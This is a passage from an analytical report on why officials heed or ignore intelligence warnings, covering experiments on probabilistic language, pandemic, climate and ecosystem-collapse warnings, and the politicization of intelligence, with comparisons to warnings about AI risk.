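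That may be part of the reason, but a comparison in the same article suggests a simpler one. Its author was then running an intelligence team at a large company, and the team predicted the start of the war to within a day. The company raised its state of readiness and moved its people before the invasion. Moving employees is fairly cheap and entirely within a company's power, whereas stopping a nuclear-armed state from invading its neighbour is neither cheap nor entirely within a government's power. It was also not obvious that governments should impose sanctions early, because the threat of sanctions deters only until they are imposed. So the slow response reflected a lack of good options as well as a failure to act.

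### Warning as persuasion

All of these accounts treat the warning itself as more or less given. Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto think that scholars have blamed officials too readily and paid too little attention to how people warn. Their book *Warning about War* covers warnings to the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, and examines four conflicts in depth: Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It treats each warning as an attempt to persuade, whose success depends on who is speaking, what they say and who is listening.

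In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto argue that good warnings are less common than people believe. Writers on the Rwandan genocide often cite a long list of early warnings that governments ignored, but on closer examination many of these were vague or came from sources with little credibility, and some hardly counted as warnings at all. Meyer and Otto therefore distinguish warnings from signs of trouble. A report of arms shipments is only a sign until somebody tells an official what the shipments may lead to.

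According to Meyer, the most effective warners tended to have a good record of earlier analysis and to have already earned the trust of the official they were warning through personal contact. They also tended to know the official's agenda, share the same broad political outlook and be ready to take professional risks. Mukesh Kapila, a senior UN official in Sudan, took such a risk in 2004 when he spoke about Darfur on BBC radio. In one of the most successful warnings the researchers found, the warner described the human suffering and then explained how it would affect evangelical Christian voters and the next election.

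Policymakers are also more likely to act on a warning when they can compare it to a familiar case. European governments acted early against ethnic conflict in Macedonia in 2001 because the lessons of Kosovo were still fresh. Analysts warning about AI have no such precedent, although they can borrow one from another field.

Meyer also advises warners to include measures that an official can take straight away. But warners lose credibility if they propose something politically unthinkable, and if they propose only what is acceptable, they may leave out the one measure that would work. American intelligence analysts face an additional difficulty because their rules forbid them to shape a judgement in favour of a policy. Even so, some of their teachers now treat persuasion as part of the job. A 2024 monograph from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff,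 lists four functions of warning, including making sure that warnings "persuasively" reach people with the power to act.

The persuasion account explains why two officials can receive the same facts and only one of them responds, which Dahl's account does not. But if officials listen best to people who share their politics, a warning succeeds partly for reasons unrelated to its truth, and analysts have an incentive to sound like allies. The evidence also comes from case studies in which the researchers already knew who had been heard, so they may have missed equally well-connected people whose warnings failed and left little record.

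### Officials as their own analysts

Stephen Marrin, a scholar of intelligence, doubts that better delivery would make much difference. He argues that strategic analysis has little influence on American foreign policy because it duplicates analysis that officials already do themselves. They read, talk to foreign counterparts and form their own view. When the analysts agree with that view, their paper is redundant, and when they disagree, the officials prefer their own interpretation. Officials also make their own value judgments, such as how much risk the country should run and for what purpose, and analysts have no authority to make those judgments for them.

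This helps explain Meyer's observation that foreign-policy officials often trust secrets from human sources more than expert judgement based on open material. Officials need an agency to obtain secrets, but may feel able to judge open material themselves. That would put analysts who cover AI at a disadvantage, because much of what is known about frontier models is public or comes from companies that officials can call directly.

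Marrin's account explains why officials' views prevail, but gives no reason to think those views are better. An official's own analysis may be little more than a hunch. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) describes how senior members of the Bush administration put little systematic effort into assessing the long-term risks of invading Iraq. They assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country once Saddam Hussein had fallen.

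In RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable III-1* (2023), Thomas Fingar, who once oversaw analysis for all of US intelligence, calls distance between analysts and officials a serious impediment and considers irrelevance a far greater danger than flattery. To be useful, analysts must know what an official already knows and when the official will decide, and even the best intelligence is worthless after that date. If Marrin is right, timing also matters because analysts have a better chance of influencing officials who are still forming a view than those whose view is fixed. Closer contact may politicize analysis, a risk Kent feared more than Fingar does.

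Marrin's account explains how policymakers respond to broad judgements better than how they respond to precise facts. Few presidents would trust their own reading of world affairs over a report that named a hijacker and a flight. This makes his view easier to reconcile with Dahl's than it first appears, since Marrin and Dahl both expect strategic warnings to have little effect and tactical ones to have more.

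### How officials respond to odds

Kent wanted analysts to attach numbers to their words, and his critics feared that numbers would make guesses look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested that fear on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges and ran the same tests on 3,017 members of the public. About three-fifths of the officials were US officers at or just below the rank of colonel, a quarter were civilians from intelligence agencies, the State Department and similar bodies, and the rest were foreign officers.

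In the first experiment, 208 of the officials read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. The researchers randomly gave some officials the odds in words and others the same odds as percentages. In the middle version of the hostage story, the first group read that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound in Syria and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The second group read that the chances were 65% and 80%. The officials then rated, from one to seven, how strongly they supported the mission and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information. The other 199 officials judged only the middle version of the hostage story.

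In the group of 199, officials who saw numbers were less keen to act than those who saw words, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created an illusion of rigour. Average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The group of 208 also became more cautious about that version of the raid, by 0.92 points, but their support across all three proposals fell by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Members of the public became more cautious overall, by 0.45 points.

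Friedman and colleagues don't know whether the numbers led people to think harder or simply discouraged them. Confusion seems an unlikely cause, because people who saw numbers felt no less confident in their decisions. One possible explanation is that numbers make it easier to combine risks. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of saving them if they are, the chance of success is 52%, which sounds much worse than "likely" and "very likely".

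The result doesn't apply directly to warnings, because the odds in the hostage story were that a risky action would work, whereas the odds in a warning are that harm will occur if nobody acts. Cautious officials might respond to a number by taking precautions or by asking for more data. The increase in support for waiting makes the second response a real possibility, and the delay would matter most if the danger were growing quickly.

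In the second experiment, the 208 officials made their own estimates on 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were about 14% less accurate than those who used words, mainly because their answers were more extreme. The gap ranged from 6% to 17% under other scoring methods. Among the more accurate half of the officials, it was too small to distinguish from chance, so using numbers seems to reduce accuracy mainly for people who are already bad at estimating.

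Friedman later collected more than 60,000 such judgements from 1,894 officials from over forty countries. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true only 57% of the time, while those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. The error was larger at the high end, so they were especially prone to believe things that were false. More than two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

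This fits poorly with the idea that officials are too complacent to believe in danger, since people who accept false statements too easily ought to be easy to alarm. But overconfidence can also protect a view an official already holds, such as the view that no sensible government would invade Ukraine, and the surveys didn't test how officials respond to warnings that contradict their views. The surveys also captured quick intuitions, which can differ from careful analysis. In an earlier study, 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts were not confident enough. Analysts who hedge too much may be writing for officials who are too sure of themselves.

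Friedman also gave some of the officials a short text about the errors that earlier groups had made, which took about two minutes to read. Their average error score, where lower is better, fell from 0.291 to 0.274. That is a good improvement for so little reading, but they would still have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.250. Betts could fairly cite this as a reform that helps without curing the problem.

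### When it is rational to set a warning aside

Even officials with perfect judgement would not act on every correct warning. Suppose, using invented figures, that a certain kind of threat is real in 5% of the situations where it might arise. Analysts warn of 80% of the real threats but also raise a false alarm in 20% of the harmless situations.

In 1,000 such situations there are 50 real threats, of which the analysts catch 40. There are also 950 harmless situations, and they raise the alarm in 190 of these. They therefore issue 230 warnings, of which 40 are true:

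$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.20} \approx 17\%$$

The analysts are quite good, but real threats are so rare that most of their warnings are false. An official must decide whether a 17% chance that a warning is right is enough to act on. Suppose the threat would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a precaution would use up 20 units but prevent half of that loss. On average, the precaution saves more than it uses if the probability of the threat is above 4% (20 divided by 500), so the official should act.

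If the precaution also slows the country down, and falling behind a rival would cost another 100, the total cost is 120 and the threshold rises to 120 divided by 500, or 24%. The same official should now set the same warning aside, even while believing it. In 40 of the 1,000 situations, setting the warning aside will end in a disaster that analysts had predicted. Acting on all 230 warnings would still have been worse, since it would have cost 27,600 to avert losses of 20,000.

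The next table shows what would change the decision. Each row after the second alters one figure and keeps the cost of falling behind.

| Invented case | Probability after a warning | Threshold for action | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 17% | 4% | Yes |
| Falling behind a rival costs 100 | 17% | 24% | No |
| Analysts catch every real threat | 21% | 24% | No |
| Analysts halve their false alarms, to 10% | 30% | 24% | Yes |
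| The precaution averts 80% of the loss | 17% | 15% | Yes |
| The possible loss is 10,000 | 17% | 2.4% | Yes |

Halving the false alarms would change the decision, but catching every threat would not be enough to do so. This somewhat supports Dahl's emphasis on precise intelligence. A more effective precaution would also change the decision, even if the analysis didn't improve, which is a reason to follow Meyer's advice and attach good options to a warning.

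The last row matters most for AI. Two officials may accept the same 17% probability and reach opposite decisions because one imagines a costly accident and the other a catastrophe. As Marrin's point about values suggests, better intelligence about the probability would not settle their disagreement.

The calculation justifies inaction only if the official has estimated the harms correctly. The 100 assigned to falling behind is also a forecast and deserves the same scrutiny as the warning. Officials may also count harm to themselves. The former officer in The Cipher Brief argues that someone who acts on a false alarm suffers visible, personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true warning is spread across colleagues and predecessors. An official who counts those personal consequences will wait longer than the public interest requires.

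### The false alarms that nobody remembers

In the invented example, an inquiry that studied only the disasters would find that analysts had warned of 40 out of 50. It would probably conclude that the government had ignored excellent intelligence. It would not count the 190 false alarms, because no disaster followed them.

Meyer points out that nobody knows whether governments under-react or over-react more often. He counts the 2003 invasion of Iraq, over weapons that did not exist, and the response to the 2010 Icelandic volcanic ash cloud as over-reactions. This is a serious objection to much of the writing on failed warnings, including any argument that rests on the warnings of 2001 and 2022, since both came true. If scholars study only the dangers that governments missed, they will keep recommending more warnings and faster action, until there are more warnings than a government can act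 on.

False alarms do lasting damage to the credibility of the people who raise them. In May 1973, Israeli commanders thought an attack was more likely than they did in October, when it came. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had wrongly expected an attack in May. According to a personal account that Betts cites, this left him unable to argue effectively against the intelligence officers in October, when he was right. *Warning Against Recurring Risks*, a mathematical study of public warning agencies, treats this as a general trade-off between getting a response now and keeping the credibility to get one next time. An analyst who waits for better evidence protects that credibility but leaves less time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice, using Pearl Harbor as its example.

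Some apparent false alarms may have been correct warnings. If an attacker learns that the target is ready and calls off the attack, the analysts who predicted it will look wrong. An analyst who makes the opposite mistake and dismisses every warning can seem wise for decades. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, dismissed every prediction of war that reached him, and said he had been wrong only twice.

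The fact that warnings look clearer in hindsight doesn't excuse every official who ignored one. Dahl avoids part of the hindsight problem by comparing failures with successes, but his comparison still leaves out alarms about attacks that nobody was planning. A full answer would require a record of every warning an agency issued, the odds it gave, and what happened afterwards. The study of Canadian forecasts shows that such a record is possible. Friedman reports that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted proposals to collect this data, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Without it, an official who receives a warning has no reliable way to know how many earlier ones came true.

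## What happened to warnings about pandemics, climate and ecosystem collapse?

Most research on failed warnings is about attacks, where analysts try to discover an enemy's plan. Natural pandemics, climate change and the death of coral reefs involve no such plan. The risk builds over years, scientists publish most of the evidence, and governments must pay for prevention long before anyone sees a benefit. Loss of control of an AI system would share most of these features, so warnings about pandemics, climate and ecosystem collapse are the closest precedents for warnings about AI.

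### Pandemics before 2020

American intelligence agencies warned about infectious disease two decades before COVID-19, in *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (Noah and Fidas, 2000), an unclassified National Intelligence Estimate that several prominent epidemiologists reviewed. By the end of April 2000 the Clinton administration had formally determined that HIV/AIDS threatened national security, according to a *Washington Post* article cited in the University of Pennsylvania's copy of the estimate. The estimate may have contributed to that decision, but AIDS had already killed millions of people, so officials were responding to a visible disaster as well as a forecast.

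The National Intelligence Council's 2008 report *Global Trends 2025* included a one-page scenario about a new respiratory disease. The disease would probably emerge somewhere like China or Southeast Asia, where many people live close to animals. Health authorities would respond slowly, and travellers without symptoms would carry it abroad. In Shorenstein APARC's *APARC Fellow Thomas Fingar on the U.S. Intelligence Report*, Fingar, who oversaw the report, says the scenario was meant to make policymakers think past the end of their own administration, not to predict a pandemic. But it gave no odds, so an official deciding on next year's budget had little reason to prioritize it.

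The annual threat assessments of 2017, 2018 and 2019 all warned that a new strain of influenza could cause a pandemic and that the world was unprepared. Over the same period the government reduced its defences. TIME reports that Trump's aides dismissed the National Security Council's global health security staff in May 2018, and that the administration closed a $30 million fund for complex crises. Dahl notes that funding for PREDICT, an American programme that searched the world for animal viruses likely to infect people, ended in September 2019. Before the 2017 inauguration, the outgoing administration had also taken incoming Trump officials through an exercise about a flu pandemic.

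The same administration did respond to other parts of the threat assessments. According to TIME, the assessments also raised concerns about a shrinking American lead in AI, and the February 2020 budget request sought large increases for AI research. The intelligence may not have caused the request, since the White House already wanted to lead in AI. Still, the warning about falling behind, unlike the one about influenza, matched what officials already planned to do.

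### The briefings of January and February 2020

In December 2022, Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee published a detailed account of the early warnings. The table combines dates from Dahl, CNN's *US intel agencies likely missed chances to investigate Covid pandemic's origin* (2022) and a statement by Adam Schiff, who chaired the committee at the time.

| Date | Warning | Audience |
|---|---|---|
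| 31 December 2019 | An analyst at the National Center for Medical Intelligence, a small military unit, flags a public notice about undiagnosed pneumonia in China | Users of the unit's tracking tool |
| 23 January 2020 | A briefer says the virus does "not appear that deadly" | President Trump |
| 24 January | The medical unit puts the chance of a global pandemic within four months at "roughly even" | Readers of its reports |
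| 28 January | Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, insists that "this will be a really big thing" | Trump and others at his briefing |
| 29 January | An intelligence briefing includes a warning about the virus | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Early February | Analysts conclude that containment is not likely | Readers of the President's Daily Brief |
| Mid-February | Officials give a classified briefing | House Intelligence Committee |

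The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, less than seven weeks after the medical unit put the odds of one at roughly even. The day before the unit published that estimate, the president had heard that the virus did not seem very deadly. Both judgements could have been honest, because the unit's was about how far the virus would spread and the other was about how many of the infected it would kill. Someone who heard only the judgement about deaths would have had little reason to worry.

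Trump had changed his mind by 7 February, when he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even severe flu. Dahl points out that it may not have been the intelligence agencies that convinced him, since he had spoken to the Chinese president the day before. His administration had restricted travel from China at the end of January. But he had told an audience in Michigan that the situation was "very well under control", and he did not declare a national emergency until 13 March. He later defended his public statements as an effort to stay positive.

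So the president had received the warning and, by early February, apparently believed in the danger. The failure came at the later steps of prioritizing the warning and acting on it. But this account comes from Democrats judging a Republican president, and they never obtained the President's Daily Briefs themselves, only drafts and interviews. Dahl also warns against blaming Trump alone, since many other countries and several American states were slow.

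The agencies also had failings. They did not order a general increase in collection on the virus until 29 January. Fortune (2023) reports that the committee's Democrats found the most useful early warnings came from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts rather than from spies or intercepts. The medical unit that first saw the danger was part of the Defense Department, where, in Schiff's view, it lacked the prominence to get the attention of the White House or Congress.

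COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, but the pandemic did not hold governments' attention for long. ODNI reported in a 2023 National Intelligence Estimate that major donor governments had moved attention and money from global health to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and to economic problems at home.

### Climate

The agencies took up climate change partly under pressure from Congress. Fingar (2008), in *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change*, told two House committees that the work had begun after an internal review in 2006 and had grown when Congress drafted language about it in 2007. In a later lecture, which emptywheel's *Thomas Fingar on the Politics of NIE/NIAs* (2009) quotes at length, he retold the story as a dialogue that he admitted to having simplified and invented. A member of Congress asks for an estimate, and Fingar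 replies that his council knows nothing about climate science. The member then asks for one on "the geopolitics of global climate change", which leaves Fingar no excuse to refuse. He suspected that some Democrats also wanted to use the estimate to attack the Bush administration.

The analysts took their climate science from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, and did not evaluate it themselves. They judged that climate change would affect American security in many ways by 2030, mostly through its effects on other countries. They thought it was unlikely to make any state fail on its own, but that it would worsen poverty, social tensions and weak government. They also judged that its effect on world economic growth by then would probably be minimal, and that American farmers might gain. The Los Angeles Times' *As the world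 heats up, so may conflicts* called the assessment the agencies' most comprehensive on climate change to date.

These were careful judgements, and an official could reasonably have concluded from them that the problem could wait. The harm would mount after 2030, beyond the period the analysts assessed.

Fingar summarized the assessment in public, but the agencies kept the full text secret. It was still secret 17 years later, when the National Security Archive's *Archive Calls on DNI to Declassify 2008 Report on Security Implications* (2025) quoted a description of it as containing "no secret stuff". *How keeping climate data classified hurts developing countries* (2025) argues that such secrecy most harmed people in poor countries, who could have used the information.

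Climate then became a regular item in the annual threat assessments, but few if any policies can be traced to these passages. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump, so its policy followed elections much more closely than intelligence. National Security Archive (2025) blames part of the problem on the Pentagon's description of climate change as a "threat multiplier", which it thinks confined the subject for more than twenty years. Officials who are told that a danger multiplies other threats may keep working on those threats rather than on the danger itself. The common judgement that AI magnifies existing dangers could have the same effect.

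In June 2019 Rod Schoonover, a scientist and senior analyst at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, prepared testimony for the House Intelligence Committee. His *Statement for the Record* (2019) repeated the 2008 judgement that climate change alone was unlikely to cause states to fail in the next few decades. It also warned that several changes happening at once could bring severe surprises. The surviving draft includes the White House's comments and deletions. Someone at the National Security Council called the draft climate-alarm propaganda and "not objective testimony at all". Another comment dismissed tipping points (thresholds beyond which a natural system changes abruptly) as a slogan designed to frighten people who don't understand science. The editors struck out most of the section on the scientific evidence.

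The White House's National Security Council, Office of Management and Budget and Office of Legislative Affairs objected to the text, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). The State Department's bureau refused to make the changes. Schoonover spoke at the hearing, but the White House would not let him enter his written statement in the record. The reason given in an internal email of 4 June was that the science did not match the administration's views, according to *New York Times* reporting in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Testimony on climate raises fuss* (2019). Schoonover resigned the next month, according to the Portland Press Herald.

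Relying on outside science had protected the analysts in 2008, because the US government had itself reviewed the IPCC's report. In 2019 the same reliance left them open to a charge they could not rebut with secret intelligence. One commenter argued that the published research was biased because governments and foundations had for decades rewarded findings that supported alarm.

In October 2021, under President Biden, the agencies published a National Intelligence Estimate on climate, in which they judged that the risks to American interests would grow as the physical effects worsened and countries argued over how to respond. The March 2025 annual threat assessment was the first in more than a decade to omit climate. Sikorsky (2025), in *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate*, notes that even a passage on Russia and the Arctic did not mention melting ice.

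Senator Angus King of Maine asked the intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, about the omission of climate change at a hearing that senators spent mostly on a leaked group chat, according to Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025). TIME reports that Gabbard replied that the assessment focused on "the most extreme and critical direct threats" and said she did not recall telling the agencies to avoid the subject. The agencies had said since 2008 that climate change would harm the United States mainly through its effects on other countries, so limiting the assessment to direct threats excludes it however severe the harm. *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change* (Sikorsky, 2026) reports that climate was missing again the following year.

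### Ecosystem collapse

The British government published a national security assessment of ecosystem collapse on 20 January 2026. The environment department led the work and drew on expertise from the Ministry of Defence and the Joint Intelligence Committee, according to The Ecologist's *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'*. So the assessment is not solely the work of the intelligence agencies, though news reports have often described it that way.

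The UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* identified six ecosystems that matter most to Britain, among them the Amazon rainforest, the Himalayas and the coral reefs of Southeast Asia. It expressed high confidence that every critical ecosystem was on a path to collapse. It described a "realistic possibility" (about 40% to just under 50%) that some would start to collapse from 2030 and others from 2050, with low confidence in those dates. It also judged that Britain was unlikely to keep its food supply secure if collapse led countries to compete for food, unless the country made its food system much more resilient.

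The government had planned to publish the assessment in October 2025, before that year's UN climate summit. *The Times* reported that the prime minister's office vetoed publication at the last minute because officials found the assessment too negative. The government released a 14-page document after a freedom of information request from the think tank Green Alliance. *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (Ares, Morter and Bolton, 2026) sets out this history for members of Parliament and cites the newspaper as the source for the veto. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse* says only that Downing Street "reportedly" delayed the assessment. The account of who held it back, and why, comes from press reports that ministers have not confirmed.

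*The Times* also said it had seen a longer internal version, which discussed eco-terrorism in Britain and tension between China, India and Pakistan that might lead to nuclear war. When a Commons committee asked for that version, the government said it had withheld nothing from the committee and did not comment on media reports about internal analysis. A minister, Baroness Hayman, told the House of Lords that the assessment was a planning tool and "not a prediction". That is only partly right, because the authors set out to examine a reasonable worst case but also attached dates and odds to it.

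The delay may have brought the assessment more readers than releasing it on time would have. Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Demands Full Release of Report Warning of Ecosystem Collapse* (2026) reports that the Green Party leader called for the full text in September. More than 130,000 people signed a petition for a national briefing on climate and nature risks, and the House of Commons Library lists a debate on it for 16 November. But much of this argument has been about access to the document, with less attention to Britain's food supply.

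### Biological defence in 1998

President Bill Clinton once acted on a warning about a biological disaster that had not happened. Early in 1998 he read *The Cobra Event*, a novel by Richard Preston in which a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York, and asked officials whether such an attack was possible. In March, officials did badly in an exercise about an engineered virus spreading near the Mexican border. In April Clinton met a group of scientists and other outside experts, who urged the government to store vaccines and drugs. In May he announced a national stockpile, and the White House soon asked Congress for nearly $300 million for biological defence.

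Journalists gave the novel much of the credit, but other factors had already made action more likely. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Iraq had admitted that year that it had made biological weapons. Richard Clarke, whose warnings about al-Qaeda later achieved much less, was already pressing for stronger defences inside the White House. Each step also addressed a different doubt. The novel made the danger vivid, the exercise exposed the government's weakness, and the experts proposed something the government could buy.

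Clinton's response doesn't prove that the warning was correct. No attack as large as the one in the novel has followed, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The stockpile might still have been a sensible purchase, because insurance can be worth buying even if the disaster never happens.

### What separated the warnings

The entries in this table are rough judgements, especially on cost.

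| Warning | Specificity | Cost of acting | Clash with policy | Sponsor | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, 2000–2019 | Type of disease and likely region; no odds | Low | Slight, but low priority | White House health security staff, until 2018 | Exercises and programmes, some later cut |
| Pandemic, early 2020 | Even odds within four months | Very high | Strong; the president was reassuring the public | Pottinger | Travel limits; emergency declared in March |
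| Climate, 2008–2026 | Regional effects over decades | Very high | Varied with the president | Members of Congress; Biden's officials | Regular reporting, then omission |
| Ecosystems, 2025–2026 | Six places; uncertain dates | High, and shared with other countries | Some, by press accounts | Environment department | Release after an information request |
| Biological attack, 1998 | Method, but no known plot | Low | None | The president | Money and a stockpile |

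Specificity doesn't explain which warnings officials acted on. Clinton acted on a work of fiction, while the medical analysts of January 2020 gave both odds and a deadline. This seems to count against Dahl's view that precise warnings are the ones that work, though he could answer that Clinton was preparing for a type of attack and did not have to stop a particular one. Low cost helps but is not enough, since officials let virus surveillance lapse even though it was cheap.

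The 1998 warning differed from the others most clearly in who sponsored it and how well it fitted existing policy. These two advantages are hard to separate, because leaders rarely sponsor a warning that contradicts what they are doing. The 1998 warning also involved a human enemy, unlike the others. Five cases picked because they are well known can't show which of these differences mattered most.

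### How far the precedents apply to AI

The main argument for using these cases is that analysts would face the same handicaps with AI. They would depend on outside scientists, as in 2008, and would have few secrets to offer. If prevention worked, nobody could point to the disaster it had prevented. The American agencies' foreign focus limited their work on climate too. Schoonover noted in his written testimony that they did not assess climate change's direct effects on the United States.

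AI changes faster than climate, which weakens the comparison between them. In 2008, analysts could look 22 years ahead on climate and expect their evidence to remain useful, but the British forecast on AI and hacking from January 2024 needed a successor after 16 months. A government that drops climate from its reports can restore it a few years later and find the problem worse but recognizable. It may not be able to do the same with AI. In early 2020, only ten weeks passed between the first flagged notice and the declaration of a pandemic, which makes that period a better guide to a fast danger, though not an encouraging one.

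Unlike in the other cases, the companies that make AI also warn about their own products. Viruses have no manufacturer, and oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science. Warnings from AI companies ought to be more persuasive, because these companies know the technology best and seem to have good reason to stay quiet, but officials can see the warnings as self-serving. The White House commenter of 2019 thought climate scientists profited from alarm, and Klippenstein has said much the same about technologists.

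Experts also agree less about the size of the danger from AI than about climate change. The IPCC gave the analysts of 2008 a baseline that governments had already accepted. The nearest equivalent for AI, the *International AI Safety Report*, first appeared in full in January 2025 and records wide disagreement among experts. Agreement on climate didn't guarantee action, so this difference probably matters less than it first seems. But disagreement does make a warning easier to dismiss, because an official who doubts it can find a qualified scientist who doubts it too.

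The dangers from AI don't all have the same precedent. A terrorist who used a model to design a pathogen would fit the pattern of 1998, with an enemy, a familiar kind of attack and defences that a government could buy. Loss of control over AI looks more like climate change or an early pandemic, because it needs no enemy and the remedy may be to slow down something the government wants. If these cases are any guide, officials will act on AI-assisted bioterrorism sooner than on loss of control, even if analysts judge the two equally likely.

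## When does political pressure change the intelligence itself?

In 2019, White House officials tried to cut the climate science from Rod Schoonover's testimony. They left behind a marked-up draft that shows which changes they wanted. Most political pressure on intelligence is much harder to see, and some of it succeeds in changing the intelligence.

The political scientist Joshua Rovner defines politicization as the manipulation of intelligence to reflect policy preferences. In *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he separates it from neglect, in which officials ignore intelligence or use only the parts that support what they already think. Politicizing a warning changes what everyone else, including Congress and the next president, will read, whereas a neglected warning stays on file for others to read.

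### Orders, hints and silence

In the crudest form of political pressure, officials tell analysts which line to follow or edit a text until it reaches a different conclusion. Emily Harding, who directs the intelligence programme at the think tank CSIS, describes this overt pressure in CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*. Officials can also hint at what they want by mocking an analyst for missing something "obvious", leaving a critic out of a meeting, suggesting that people who hold out could lose their jobs, or promoting those who go along.

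An analyst who has learned from such hints may soften a judgement before anyone objects. This kind of self-censorship is the hardest to detect because the stronger judgement never appeared in a draft.

Officials also shape intelligence by choosing the questions. Paul Pillar, who oversaw Middle East assessments for all the US intelligence agencies from 2000 to 2005, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that "politically inspired questions" can determine where agencies put their resources. Even if every answer is honest, the agencies will end up with far more information on the threats officials ask about than on others.

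Finally, officials can leave the secret assessment unchanged and publish only the parts that help them, which gives the public a slanted version it can't check. Rovner would call some of this neglect, while Pherson and Pherson, in a textbook for analysts, list cherry-picking as politicization.

Officials can ask hard questions without politicizing intelligence. The presidential commission that examined the Iraq intelligence thought officials were entitled to question a judgement, even because they disliked it. War and Decision, a website that defends the case for the Iraq war, quotes the commission on this point with approval. The commission had a point, since analysts are sometimes wrong and someone has to challenge them. A fair test for politicization is whether the official would accept the same answer if analysts gave it a second time.

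Analysts can politicize intelligence too. Warner (2019), in *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*, describes a case from the Vietnam War. From 1965, CIA economists insisted that North Vietnam was not moving arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville, despite growing signs that it was. They conceded the point only in mid-1970, after Cambodian officers who had overthrown the country's ruler showed the Americans proof. A CIA historian later interviewed the participants and found that some had been determined not to give the military an excuse to expand the war into Cambodia. President Nixon, who had accused the agency of slanting its reports, was partly right. Warner adds that politicians also use accusations of politicization to strengthen their own side in a policy debate.

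### Why leaders press analysts instead of ignoring them

*Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) finds that domestic politics explains why a leader would risk a scandal by changing an intelligence estimate instead of ignoring it. Leaders who have publicly committed to a controversial policy need to win over doubters, and intelligence agencies are unusually persuasive because people assume they know secrets. Strong opposition at home therefore gives a leader a reason to want the agencies' public support. A leader who has made no such commitment, or who faces little opposition, can ignore the analysts at less risk.

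Rovner tests the argument on pairs of cases. President Lyndon Johnson's administration at first ignored intelligence on Vietnam and only later politicized it. In 1967 the American military command in Saigon put enemy strength at just under 300,000, while CIA analysts thought it was closer to 500,000 if the count included part-time village militia. The officers had a reasonable argument for excluding the militia, many of whom were poorly armed and rarely left their villages. But they also cabled Washington that a higher total would lead journalists to doubt the progress the government had been reporting. In September the CIA gave way, and the estimate circulated within the government that November left the militia out. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked cities and towns across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive.

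The timing fits Rovner's argument. In SMU's *Why U.S. intelligence is right about Iran*, Rovner explains that CIA analysts had been pessimistic about the Vietnam War for years, but by 1967 opposition to the war was growing and Johnson's officials needed optimistic assessments to counter it.

Pressure can also inflate a threat. Two years later, the Nixon administration pressed the agencies to exaggerate the danger from Soviet missiles because it wanted Congress to approve a disputed missile defence programme. The best-known case came in 1976, when critics of the CIA thought it had become too relaxed about the Soviet Union. George H. W. Bush, then CIA director, agreed to let panels of outside experts examine the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The panel remembered as "Team B", led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was made up of people already known for taking a darker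 view of Soviet aims.

Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Its members found no sign of one type of advanced system for detecting submarines, but suggested that the Soviets might have one that the Americans had missed. They expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. The official estimate for 1976 was grimmer than earlier ones, and the outsiders' views soon leaked to the newspapers.

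An outside review was reasonable because the agencies had underestimated Soviet weapons deployments in the late 1960s, as Nixon complained at the time. But the organisers chose reviewers who agreed with one another before they had seen the evidence, so nobody had to tell them what to write.

Team B fits Rovner's argument less well than Vietnam does. President Gerald Ford faced opposition, including a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination. But Ford was negotiating arms control with the Soviet Union, and the exercise made that policy harder to defend. It seems that leaders may allow pressure on intelligence in order to placate their critics as well as to defeat them.

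### What the inquiries into Iraq asked

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of Rovner's conditions held in the United States and Britain. Analysts in both countries already suspected that Iraq had kept some banned weapons. They knew little because United Nations inspectors had left in 1998, and according to FPRI, they were candid about this until mid-2002. That summer both governments set out to overcome public doubts about the threat, and the analysts' tone changed.

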